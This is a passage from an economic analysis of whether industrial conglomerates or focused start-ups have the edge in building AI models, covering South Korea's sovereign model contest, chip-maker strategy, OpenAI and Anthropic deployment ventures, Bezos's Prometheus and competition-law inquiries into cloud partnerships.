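| Upstage | Focused start-up | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
| LG AI Research | Industrial conglomerate | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Motif | Focused start-up | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

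Motif was eliminated even though its model did best on the standard tests. It scored 2.4 points higher than SK Telecom on those tests, but 2.2 points lower with the experts and 5.0 points lower with the users.

Kan and colleagues thought this was a bad decision. The user trials were not blind, so testers may have favoured names they knew, and the experts graded criteria such as "ecosystem impact", where a large company has an obvious advantage. The ministry answered that Motif had done worse on usability and practical application, which counted for a lot. It praised SK Telecom for putting its model into large-scale commercial use, according to Lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Both sides may have a point. A model can be tuned to do well on public tests and still be awkward to use. But SK Telecom deployed its model through a captive channel, so the scale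 of use reflects its customer base more than the quality of the model.

On capability, the start-ups Motif and Upstage ranked above the two chaebol teams, SK Telecom and LG. Motif had 768 B200 chips, fewer than SK Telecom had in its own cluster, and the start-ups' models were less than half the size of the chaebol models. A late start doesn't explain the result either, because SK Telecom and LG had both trained large language models before ChatGPT came out in 2022. But if the type of owner made no difference, two start-ups would still take the top two of four places by chance one time in six.

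LG's slide also shows how briefly a lead can last. Its first-round model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index in January, seventh among the world's open-weight models, according to The Korea Times (2026). Its much larger successor scored 31 in August, by which time rivals had improved. Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, so the one-point fall means nothing by itself. The laboratory's co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, said that small models could not close the gap with the leading companies and that LG had to go through this stage to reach frontier scale, as 안 and 서 report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (2026). That may be right, since a laboratory can easily lose ground for a while when it changes its training method to suit a larger model.

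All four Korean models were well behind the frontier. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 when Anthropic released it that summer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Motif reached 77 percent of that score, Upstage 61 percent, SK Telecom 57 percent and LG 51 percent. Upstage soon had a second model that scored 42. These percentages only roughly measure progress toward the ministry's 95 percent target, because half the index points may not mean half the ability, but no plausible conversion would put any of the four near it. In *AAII* (Kim, 2026), Artificial Analysis still ranked South Korea a clear third among countries, after the United States and China. The Korean models had 300 to 750 billion parameters, while the largest American ones had several trillion.

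The three teams left in South Korea's sovereign model project face another evaluation, with two finalists due in February 2027, but the government will start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion (Lee, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026). Of that, 3.9 trillion won will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and companies will have to match the public investment (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). Firms outside the final two can also apply (Jie, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, 2026). The larger budget will suit groups with more money, so the chaebol may do better in this contest than in the last one, though more because of their size than their diversification.

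### What the chaebol own

SK owns the kinds of businesses that are supposed to give industrial conglomerates an edge in AI. SK hynix makes memory chips, SK Innovation is an energy company, and SK Telecom runs a mobile network. More than 20 institutions, including SK hynix and SK Innovation, signed letters of intent to use SK Telecom's first-round model and test it in their own operations, according to a company announcement carried by AAP, *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1, Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model*. SK is trying to secure a steady supply of real industrial problems from its own affiliates. But letters of intent don't themselves provide training data, and there is no public test of what the affiliates' feedback added to the second model.

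LG's team included its telecoms company, LG Uplus, and its computer-services company, LG CNS, but its key hardware partner, the chip designer FuriosaAI, came from outside the group. Upstage also worked with FuriosaAI and offered its model to the public through the web portal Daum, so a start-up could get much the same help by contract.

Being in a business group also made it harder for SK to use its best asset, the memory-chip maker SK hynix. In 2021 SK Telecom split off its investments, including the group's stake in SK hynix, into a new company called SK Square. The group's memory profits and its main AI laboratory are now in separate listed companies with different shareholders. Korean groups have moved cash between members before, but outside shareholders in SK hynix would have good reason to object to paying for SK Telecom's language model.

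Samsung is the most interesting of the three because it led none of the five teams. It makes memory chips and phones and runs some of the world's most advanced factories. It has trained its own models, called Gauss, but many AI features on its Galaxy phones run on Google's Gemini. Kan and colleagues report that Samsung plans a computing centre with more than 50,000 Nvidia processors, about 65 times as many as Motif had. When Samsung announced the project in 2025, it said the centre would help it design and make chips.

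### Selling memory to the frontier

Samsung's choice makes sense if supplying frontier developers is more profitable than competing with them. Every AI chip needs fast memory, and SK hynix and Samsung are two of the three large companies that make it, so they earn money whichever developer is ahead. In 2025 SK hynix reported an operating profit of about 47 trillion won, ten times the government's planned spending on its frontier programme. If SK hynix had put all of that profit into an AI laboratory, it would still not have matched the roughly 67 trillion won ($50 billion) that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026, and it would have given up a nearly certain income for a small chance of leading.

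Joining could also damage the memory business. Kan and colleagues think Nvidia has probably secured favourable 2027 prices on SK hynix's memory, alongside its work with the wider SK group on data centres, though they stress that the final terms could differ. If they are right, SK is getting access to Nvidia's processors partly by selling it cheaper memory. SK hynix's 2025 sales were about 97 trillion won, so a concession worth 5 percent of that would cost about as much as the whole public frontier programme.

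Memory is a highly cyclical business, and SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023. A memory group therefore has good reason to diversify into AI, since owning a successful developer would give it some protection against the next slump. But an AI boom raised memory profits, so the two businesses could easily fall together, and the AI developer would then lose its funding when it most needed it.

SK is also starting to rent out data centres. Under a plan announced in July 2026, Korean companies are to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, of which SK is responsible for 5, the energy and retail group GS for 2.4 and Naver for 1. Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. SpaceX has entered a similar business in a different way.

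### China's groups and its start-ups

China has more developers of each kind, and they are closer to the frontier. Alibaba and Tencent are digital groups. Huawei and Xiaomi make physical products, from telephone networks to cars. Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek do little besides AI.

The next table gives their best scores in three lists from Artificial Analysis: *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April; a September update, as copied by the newsletter The Code; and *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교*, which was current in November and covers only open-weight models. The index changed between the lists, so scores can be compared only within a column.

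| Developer | Kind of owner | April 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model anywhere | | 60 | 53 | – |
| Moonshot | Focused | 54 | 44 | 46 |
| Z.ai | Focused | – | 44 | 32 |
| DeepSeek | Focused | 52 | 36 | 33 |
| Tencent | Digital group | – | – | 35 |
| Alibaba | Digital group | – | 40 | 20 (a small model) |
| Xiaomi | Industrial conglomerate | 54 | – | 30 |

Xiaomi's April result is the best so far by any industrial conglomerate other than SpaceX. Its MiMo model tied with Moonshot's for first place among open-weight models, six points behind the leader, which suggests that a maker of phones and washing machines can build a good general model. By November Xiaomi was 16 points behind Moonshot, but the others were roughly as far behind. Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi were within five points of one another, too small a gap to show whether the type of owner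 matters. Moonshot's lead may be partly due to size, since its model has 2.8 trillion parameters and Tencent's has 774 billion. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Xiaomi's model has a trillion parameters and scored below both Tencent's and DeepSeek's.

Did Xiaomi's cars and appliances help? Nothing in the scores suggests it. The index tests programming, science and office work, not physical tasks.

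Among Chinese groups, Huawei should benefit most from its breadth. American export rules keep it from buying Nvidia's best chips, so it designs its own Ascend processors and trains its Pangu models on them, which very few companies can do. But none of its models is among the dozen in Artificial Analysis' November list. Huawei's chips have a wider market than its models, and selling them to other developers is the same kind of business as selling memory.

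Groups and start-ups are also less separate than they appear in the table. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of Moonshot, and both Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Zhipu. A group that owns a stake in a rival laboratory hedges its bet on its own, because it shares in the gain if the start-up wins. It also does not have to persuade its own managers to fund the start-up's ideas.

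DeepSeek, an odder case, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up the laboratory in 2023. The fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its trading research before American export controls took effect, and its profits paid for DeepSeek's early work. This was a very good internal capital market because the owner understood the technology, had already paid for the hardware, and did not need to show outside investors a product. DeepSeek counts as a focused developer because models are its main business, but it needed a parent willing to wait for returns to get started. It did not need a problem stream or a channel, and there is little sign that the share-trading business supplied anything beyond money and equipment.

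### General Electric and Predix

General Electric (GE) tried to build a software business around its wide range of industrial products a decade before the current AI boom. It made jet engines, power turbines, locomotives and medical scanners, all full of sensors. In 2011 GE committed $1 billion to a software centre in California, and it later built Predix, a platform to collect data from machines, predict failures and let other companies write applications for it. Jeffrey Immelt, the chief executive, wanted GE to be one of the world's ten largest software companies by 2020.

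The plan had the two advantages that advocates of industrial conglomerates look for. GE's own divisions supplied problems to solve, and its customers already trusted it with their turbines.

GE's industrial software platform, Predix, went badly. GE first planned to run it in its own data centres, then moved it to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Much of the early demand came from GE's own divisions, whose machines had less in common than the plan assumed. A model that predicts wear in a jet engine needs different data and different experts from one that monitors a wind farm, so each new use was almost a new project. Jeff Immelt, GE's chief executive, left in 2017. In 2018, having spent billions of dollars on the effort, GE sold most of ServiceMax, a software company it had bought for $915 million in 2016, and announced that it would put its industrial software into a separate company with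 about $1.2 billion in annual revenue.

A slump in GE's power-turbine business and old liabilities in its finance arm did far more damage to the company than Predix, which did not cause its breakup. GE spun off its healthcare business in 2023 and its energy business in 2024. The energy company took most of what remained of GE's digital arm, and the aerospace company kept the name.

How much this carries over to AI depends on why Predix failed. If it failed because every machine needed its own model, a general model that can read manuals, drawings and sensor logs removes much of the problem. If it failed because customers were reluctant to hand their operating data to a supplier, or because headquarters set sales targets before the product worked, a better model won't help. Both kinds of problem probably contributed, and one case isn't enough to show how much each mattered.

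### Siemens, Hitachi and Reliance

Surviving industrial groups have mostly chosen to adapt other companies' models. Siemens, the German maker of trains and factory equipment, announced an assistant with Microsoft in 2023 that uses OpenAI's models to help engineers write code for industrial machines. In 2025 it said it was developing its own industrial model, also with Microsoft's help, to work with engineering drawings and sensor readings. Such a model could be very useful in a factory even if its general abilities were far below the frontier, and Siemens has not suggested that it should approach the frontier.

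Hitachi, which builds railways and power grids, agreed in 2024 to put Microsoft's AI into its products and services. It contributes knowledge of how the equipment behaves and relies on another company for the general model.

Reliance, the Indian group that runs oil refineries, shops and the country's largest mobile network, made the same choice, though its asset was access to customers rather than engineering data. In 2025 it set up an AI subsidiary and a joint venture with Meta to build business tools on Meta's open models. Later that year it began giving its Jio mobile customers 18 months of Google's paid Gemini service free. Jio gave Reliance a captive channel to hundreds of millions of people, and Reliance used it to distribute another company's model. This is roughly what Teece's reasoning predicts. Siemens, whose engineering data are harder to sell than access to customers, is the only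 one of the three building something of its own.

### Groups that had the assets and stayed out

GE's failure and SpaceX's enormous purchase of xAI are well known, but a conglomerate that just subscribes to a model such as Claude makes no news. A list of well-known attempts will therefore exaggerate both how often industrial groups try to build AI and how dramatically their attempts end.

Looking at all large industrial groups, not just those that tried to build AI, gives a less exciting but probably more accurate picture. In 2025 South Korea's five largest chaebol were Samsung, SK, Hyundai, LG and Lotte. SK and LG led teams in the national contest. Hyundai's software company 42dot joined SK Telecom's team, and a Lotte company joined NC AI's, which was eliminated in the first round. Samsung did not lead a team, and neither did GS, a group outside the top five with 2.4 gigawatts of data centres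 to build. None of the five has produced a frontier model.

Outside Korea, Apple is the clearest example of a rich group choosing not to compete in frontier AI. It designs its own chips and sells more than 200 million phones a year, but in January 2026 it announced that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini.

The absence of Apple and Samsung from frontier AI is ambiguous evidence. They may have judged, knowing their own assets better than any outsider does, that their breadth would not produce a better model than they could rent. Or they may have tried on a small scale, fallen behind and rented out of necessity, in which case their absence reflects a shortage of researchers or an unwillingness to take risks. Samsung's Gauss and Apple's own earlier models fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. The difference matters less than it seems for a lasting edge, because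 a group that can rent a frontier model on good terms is renting from a developer that built it without the group's factories and phones.

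## Focused developers that get problems and customers by contract

Siemens, Hitachi and Reliance rent general models from the companies that build them. AI developers can also use contracts to get problems, data and customers from businesses they don't own. Teece's fruit grower could lease out his grass without keeping sheep, and since late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have signed several deals that test whether ordinary companies can supply their know-how by contract too. If they can, a group's own source of problems and its own sales channel are still useful, but they are a weak basis for a lasting edge.

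### What a developer can do instead of buying a business

The simplest arrangement is a customer partnership, in which a client pays for the model and reports where it fails. The developer learns only what the client notices and chooses to pass on, so it can learn more by placing its own engineers inside the client firm, a practice called forward deployment. An engineer who spends three months in a claims department will probably see errors that the staff would not think to report.

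Some arrangements involve a little ownership. Private-equity firms buy companies to improve and resell them, so a joint venture with one gives the developer access to many clients through a single negotiation. In an equity swap, the developer takes shares in the client instead of a fee.

A developer can also pay people to write problems without owning a business in their field. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models for training. This works best when experts can write both the task and a good answer from experience. It works less well for data like a turbine maker's test records, which no retired engineer can recreate from memory.

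### OpenAI and Thrive Holdings

In December 2025 OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which the investment firm Thrive Capital had set up that year to buy traditional service businesses and rebuild their work around AI. Thrive Holdings had raised more than $1 billion, according to *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* (Lamba and Hu, 2025). OpenAI paid no cash for the stake but contributes research, product and engineering staff, who work inside Thrive Holdings' companies. Thrive Holdings contributes the companies and their specialists.

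Thrive first tried using off-the-shelf products. Anuj Mehndiratta, who oversees Thrive Holdings, told Lamba and Hu that it ran into research problems much sooner than expected because those products couldn't handle the specialised work. The partners therefore use reinforcement learning, in which specialists judge a model's attempts and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they approve.

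Thrive Holdings owns the products and intellectual property from the joint work. OpenAI gets shares in Thrive Holdings and the chance to see its models fail and improve in real offices. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI can also use data from Thrive's companies to train future models, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI enters circular ownership deal with Thrive Holdings*. In the announcement from OpenAI (2025), Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, said only that the businesses had real-world data that could help improve models on specific tasks. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI has much of what an owner would have, because it can use lessons from one accounting firm in a model it sells to everyone.

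OpenAI's stake in a client affects which projects it should accept. Suppose a project costs OpenAI 3 in researchers' time and makes the client worth 10 more. With a 10 percent stake, OpenAI's share of the gain is 1, so it should refuse unless the lessons are worth more than 2 to the rest of its business. With a 40 percent stake, its share is 4 and it should agree. A full owner would gain 10. The partners haven't disclosed the size of OpenAI's actual stake, but it grows as Thrive's companies succeed, according to Sun (2025).

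Thrive Capital is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so this case doesn't cleanly separate the effects of a contract from those of ownership. A company with no such tie might have been slower to let OpenAI's researchers in. But Thrive kept the right to use other developers' models, a right that a division of a conglomerate might not have.

### Joint ventures with investment firms

In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each started a company with private-equity partners. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) put Anthropic's venture at $1.5 billion and reported that OpenAI had raised more than $4 billion for its own.

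Anthropic's partners in a new standalone firm include the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The firm can draw on its backers' network of hundreds of companies, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's engineers work alongside the firm's own staff to find uses for Claude in mid-sized companies and build the software. The first customers will include both companies that the backers own and independent ones, according to Quartz (2026).

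The investment firm TPG leads a group of 19 partners in OpenAI's venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy that brings about 150 engineers (both figures are from Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*, 2026). Tomoro had worked for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell, so even this small firm had seen a wider range of businesses than many conglomerates own.

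A private-equity firm is rather like a conglomerate in that it owns unrelated companies and can encourage them all to try the same product. Anthropic and OpenAI have in effect gained access to the range of businesses in several such groups at once. This access is temporary, since private-equity firms usually sell their companies within several years, and a new owner may prefer another supplier.

These ventures more clearly give developers a way to reach customers than a supply of problems that improve their models. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that customers wanted help getting from trial projects to everyday use. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* argued that model quality was no longer the main obstacle for businesses, and that connecting models to existing systems, checking their security and redesigning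 work were harder. Engineers who solve those problems help sell the model but do not necessarily make it more capable.

Under their standard terms, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on a business customer's data unless the customer agrees. Clients of the new ventures presumably have similar protection, although a private-equity owner could ask its companies to accept other terms. Even without the data, a developer's engineers can learn which tasks go wrong and have someone write similar ones for training.

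The ventures have little track record so far. OpenAI and Anthropic already led the Epoch index when the ventures began, so the ventures can't explain that lead. Partners can also work with both developers. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Confirms Deployment Company Launch With More Than $4 Billion Backing* lists Goldman Sachs among OpenAI's partners, and the bank also helped found Anthropic's venture. Such deals may let focused developers match a conglomerate's access to customers, but they are unlikely to keep one focused developer ahead of another.

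### Prometheus

Jeff Bezos's AI start-up Prometheus falls between the two models. Bezos founded Amazon and owns the rocket company Blue Origin, so he could have put an AI laboratory inside either, but he runs Prometheus as a separate company with Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive. In June 2026 it announced a $12 billion funding round that valued it at $41 billion, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). It had announced $6.2 billion the year before. In November Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion, less than the sum of the two rounds, perhaps because the second included some earlier commitments.

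Prometheus wants to build what its founders call an "artificial general engineer", a set of tools that would help people design, test and prepare to manufacture physical products. Bezos told Axios that getting 10 percent more thrust from an existing jet engine could take ten years, and that he wanted to make such work at least ten times faster. Because Prometheus doesn't build robots or compete with chatbots, its success would be evidence about industrial AI, and only indirectly about frontier models.

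Blue Origin is testing Prometheus's tools on two projects, according to *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI* (宇航猿, 2026). Bezos said in November that Prometheus's system could design analogue chips, radio equipment or valves in 12 hours, while a team of 10 to 20 engineers would need six to nine months. Bezos is the only source for these figures, and a design still has to work when somebody builds it.

In another trial, an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter used a single prompt to ask the system to design one. It compared several layouts and chose two rotors on one shaft, much like NASA's design. The result is less impressive because that design is public and the model's training data may have included it.

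Bajaj told Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, that Prometheus creates most of its data itself, much of it through simulations based on the laws of physics. Some of the rest comes from manufacturers that work with Prometheus to improve their processes. Bezos gave two rather different accounts of the data's value on the same day. He told CNBC, in *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), that the need for such data made Prometheus "very differentiated" from developers of language models. When Hoffman asked whether the data was proprietary, Bezos answered that moats were the last thing he was worried about.

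Ownership of industrial companies may come later. Hoffman reported that Bezos and Bajaj were raising money to buy such companies or build competitors to them, and Axios mentions reports of a $100 billion target. The two men declined to discuss it with either outlet, but Bezos told CNBC that they might buy parts of companies that could benefit from the technology. By November he was also talking about taking stakes in some firms that use the tools, so that Prometheus would share in their gains. That plan is closer to the Thrive deal than to a conglomerate.

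On 17 November an interviewer asked Bezos whether he would combine Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin, as Musk was then trying to do with his companies. Bezos replied, "That's such a funny idea. I don't see that right now" (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Such A Funny Idea*). He had earlier explained that the work deserved a team devoted to it alone. Prometheus buys computing capacity at arm's length from several suppliers, including Amazon.

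Bezos's choice is some evidence that a founder who already owns factories doesn't need to develop the AI inside the same companies, but he also had reasons unrelated to technology. A separate company can sell shares to investors who want only industrial AI, and Amazon's other shareholders don't have to pay for it. Blue Origin, his rocket company, is also more likely than an ordinary customer to try his software.

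### Where contracts are likely to fail

Bezos advised manufacturers with unique data not to share it and to guard against leaks. A contract can forbid a developer to disclose a trade secret such as a casting recipe, but it is hard to prove that the secret hasn't leaked through a trained model. This difficulty favours common ownership of the manufacturer and the developer.

Owning a plant doesn't guarantee useful data. Bezos described precision foundries where experienced workers look for cracks in X-ray images and add insulation to parts of the mould by trial and error. Many such plants lack basic digital monitoring, so a conglomerate that owned one would have to install sensors and persuade the workers to explain what they do. An outside developer could offer to pay for the same work.

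Clients also have reason to fear that they are training a future competitor, especially since Prometheus reportedly plans to buy manufacturers. If five turbine makers each let it learn from their test results and it then bought one of them, it would have everything that company knows, but the other four might stop cooperating. Something similar happened in 2025, when Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several AI developers. OpenAI and Google, which had been among its customers, moved to end their work with it. Anthropic's venture carries a milder risk, because it competes with the large consulting firms (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*). OpenAI made McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini partners in its own venture.

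Conglomerates have this problem too, and theirs is probably worse. A rocket maker would be foolish to send its designs to a model that SpaceX trains, and a car maker has reason to be wary of anything connected with Tesla. When a conglomerate enters an industry, it gains its own source of problems there, but other companies in that industry become less willing to share theirs.

Contracts work better where both sides can quickly see whether the model succeeded. OpenAI said it and Thrive started with accounting and IT services because the work is high-volume and rule-based. An accountant can check a reconciliation the same day, but it is much harder to write a payment clause that depends on whether a turbine blade lasts 20 years. Engineers' judgement is also hard to price, as Teece argued of tacit know-how, so common ownership is an advantage for this kind of work.

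Experiments on physical equipment are also slow. Bajaj told CNBC that engineers usually spend years building prototypes to prove that a design works. If a part takes nine months to design and 27 months to build and test, a system that designs it in 12 hours shortens the project by only a quarter. Outside developers are delayed further because they must agree with the manufacturer on who pays when a test stops the production line. A conglomerate can settle that with one decision, though it still loses the production.

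### How many problems each kind of company can reach

The main advantage of contracts is that they can cover many businesses. The counts below come from different dates and measure different things, but the gaps between them are large.

| Source of problems | Relationship with the AI developer | Reported number |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Origin | Same founder as Prometheus | 2 projects |
| Users of SK Telecom's model | Partly the same group | More than 20 institutions |
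| Companies in the network of Anthropic's venture | Joint venture | Hundreds |
| Clients of Thrive's accounting and IT firms | Equity swap | More than 10,000 |
| Anthropic's business customers, September 2025 | Contract | More than 300,000 |
| OpenAI's business customers, November 2025 | Contract | More than 1 million |

OpenAI had about a hundred times as many business customers as Thrive's firms had clients. The gap in useful problems is smaller, because most of those customers haven't agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. A group can decide to use its own records, so a developer might learn more from 20 affiliates that share all their data than from thousands of customers that share none. OpenAI's consumer products partly offset this disadvantage, since it can train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users opt out.

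The variety of problems matters as well as their number. For GDPval, a test of professional work published in 2025, OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from experienced people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. SpaceX, with rockets, satellites and a social network, would struggle to find so many kinds of work among its own staff. The wider selection is probably more useful for a general model, because an improvement that helps only with rocket valves will barely raise the model's score on a broad index.

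However, customers' requests are less varied than their number suggests. In Anthropic's first Economic Index, a study of Claude's use published in early 2025, about 37 percent of conversations concerned computing and mathematics. More customers of the same kind mostly bring more programming problems. Model sellers have the fewest users in the physical industries that industrial groups know best, so even a developer with a million customers may see few problems from shipyards. A developer that wants those problems can still approach a shipyard directly, and it has more than one to choose from.

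## Competition inquiries and merger law

A developer can get chips, problems to work on and customers by contract only if the companies that control them are willing to deal. A group that builds its own AI may refuse, or offer rivals worse terms than it gives itself. This could put the group ahead without improving its model, so competition authorities have looked at these groups even where their technology is unremarkable.

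### Why a merger of non-competitors is hard to challenge

When a company buys a rival, customers lose a choice, and authorities can roughly judge the loss from market shares. The usual index adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. If firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, so a merger of firms with 20 and 15 percent raises it by 600 points. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a rise of more than 100 points to a level above 1,800 creates a presumption of harm, which the companies must rebut.

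A rocket company and a car company sell nothing in common, so their merger leaves the market concentration index unchanged. The competition authority must instead show, before any harm has occurred, that the merged company could put rivals at a disadvantage, that doing so would be profitable, and that customers would end up worse off. The companies can usually point to a plausible saving, such as cheaper supply between their divisions.

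The alleged harms take several forms. A company may tie products, selling one only to buyers who also take another. It may withhold or delay inputs that rivals need, such as chips or cloud capacity. A cloud company may see private information about an AI developer that rents its servers and also competes with it. A dominant company may entrench its position by buying a business in a related market that would otherwise have helped a challenger.

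Meta came under competition scrutiny for closing one of its own services to rival AI assistants. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to bar general-purpose chatbots from January 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their assistants, while Meta's own stayed. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had built for other purposes. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the rule, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. No merger was involved, since Meta had owned WhatsApp for over a decade.

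### What American officials found in the cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents. Its staff described the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums below come from press reports and company statements that the staff collected.

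| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Google's reported investment was smaller than the cloud spending it secured in return. Google still has to pay to build and run the servers, but the arrangement limits what it can lose. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner failed.

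The investors lacked ordinary control but gained other advantages that matter more for capability. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. But under at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud, and could not reserve substantially better models for its own customers. Several partnerships gave the cloud company rights to some of the developer's core technology. Engineers from one company sometimes worked inside the other, which one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. At least one cloud company received weekly figures on its partner's revenue, which an ordinary supplier would not see.

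The FTC staff described the cloud companies' differing plans for this access but blacked out the names. One company wanted a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Executives at another agreed that there was no point in paying for generative AI twice, so the partnership partly replaced in-house development. A group following the first plan uses a focused developer to catch up, while one following the second relies on the developer for frontier models.

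Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." But Microsoft has not reached the frontier with its own models, despite having those rights and more chips than almost anyone. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said that the contract with OpenAI kept the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence by itself until late 2025, so this is an imperfect test. It still suggests that a group can see much of a rival's technology without being able to match it.

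The FTC staff drew no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law. They listed effects to watch, including those on rivals' access to chips, developers' costs of switching cloud providers and the flow of sensitive information. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then two of the five commissioners, dissented in part. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson stressed how much AI could contribute to innovation and growth. He became the FTC's chairman three days later. By that August, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke had called the inquiry's significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

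The partnerships have loosened since the staff collected their documents. When Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025, Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 percent and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business. Anthropic added Microsoft as a supplier and investor the following month, and later began renting computing capacity from SpaceX. Each supplier has less leverage over a developer that can also buy from several others.

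### Inquiries in Britain, the EU, South Korea and Japan

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same partnerships but opened no full investigations. It found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify. In March 2025, after 15 months, it decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. These rulings were about jurisdiction, so they do not show that the partnerships are harmless. The only deal the authority treated as a merger was Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, which it cleared in 2024.

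The European Commission also concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission warned in December 2024 that companies might tie AI to existing products, restrict access to chips or use partnerships to avoid merger review. Japan's competition authority published a similar list of risks in June 2025 and said new companies were still entering the market.

South Korea goes further than the others in regulating groups as such. Its fair-trade law limits shareholdings between members of the largest chaebol and forbids members to support an affiliate on unduly favourable terms. SK hynix therefore couldn't simply give its memory profits to SK Telecom's AI laboratory, even if its outside shareholders agreed. The law targets family control and unfair competition, but it also restricts the internal capital market that is supposed to give groups their advantage.

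### Removing a fee and losing a choice

Two formal models make the trade-off between efficiency and foreclosure more precise. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer that charges a fee for its foundation model and a separate company, called the deployer, that adapts it into a product. A rival foundation model arrives in the second of two periods.

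As with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's chip customers, the fee makes the deployer invest less in adaptation than would be best for the two companies together. A merger removes the fee and increases adaptation, but it also commits the merged company to its own model, so it can't switch when a rival offers one that is cheaper to adapt. The outcome depends on how much the deployer learns about the original model by using it, and how little of that experience would carry over to another model.

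In a simplified example, removing the fee is worth 3 to the two companies, and the rival's model would later be worth 5 more to the deployer if it were starting afresh. If experience with the old model is worth 1, staying with it leaves the deployer 4 worse off than switching, and the merger loses 1 overall. If that experience is worth 4, staying leaves the deployer only 1 worse off, and the merger gains 2. Xu and colleagues find the same pattern for consumers and society as a whole, with integration beneficial when learning is strong enough and sometimes harmful when it is weak.

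Their result assumes a single deployer, a fixed quality for each developer's underlying model and a merged company that never uses a rival's model. Real groups often do use rivals' models, as Samsung does with Gemini. But the last assumption is still a useful warning about SpaceX and Cursor, which Xu and colleagues mention as a company that combines models from several developers. Cursor's customers would gain from a cheaper Grok, but if SpaceX ever restricted them to Grok, they could no longer switch to whichever model was best that month. That freedom is valuable because no developer has kept a lead for long.

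### When worse service for rivals pays

In Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a provider sells access to its model to independent application makers and also runs an application of its own. It can give the others slower responses, lower limits or fewer features. Worse service drives some of their customers to the provider's application, but it also drives some application makers away, and they stop paying for access. The provider serves itself better than its rivals if

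α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

On the left, α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model's service, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival stays in the market, η is how strongly that probability responds to service quality, and q is the quality the rival receives, on a scale from 0 to 1.

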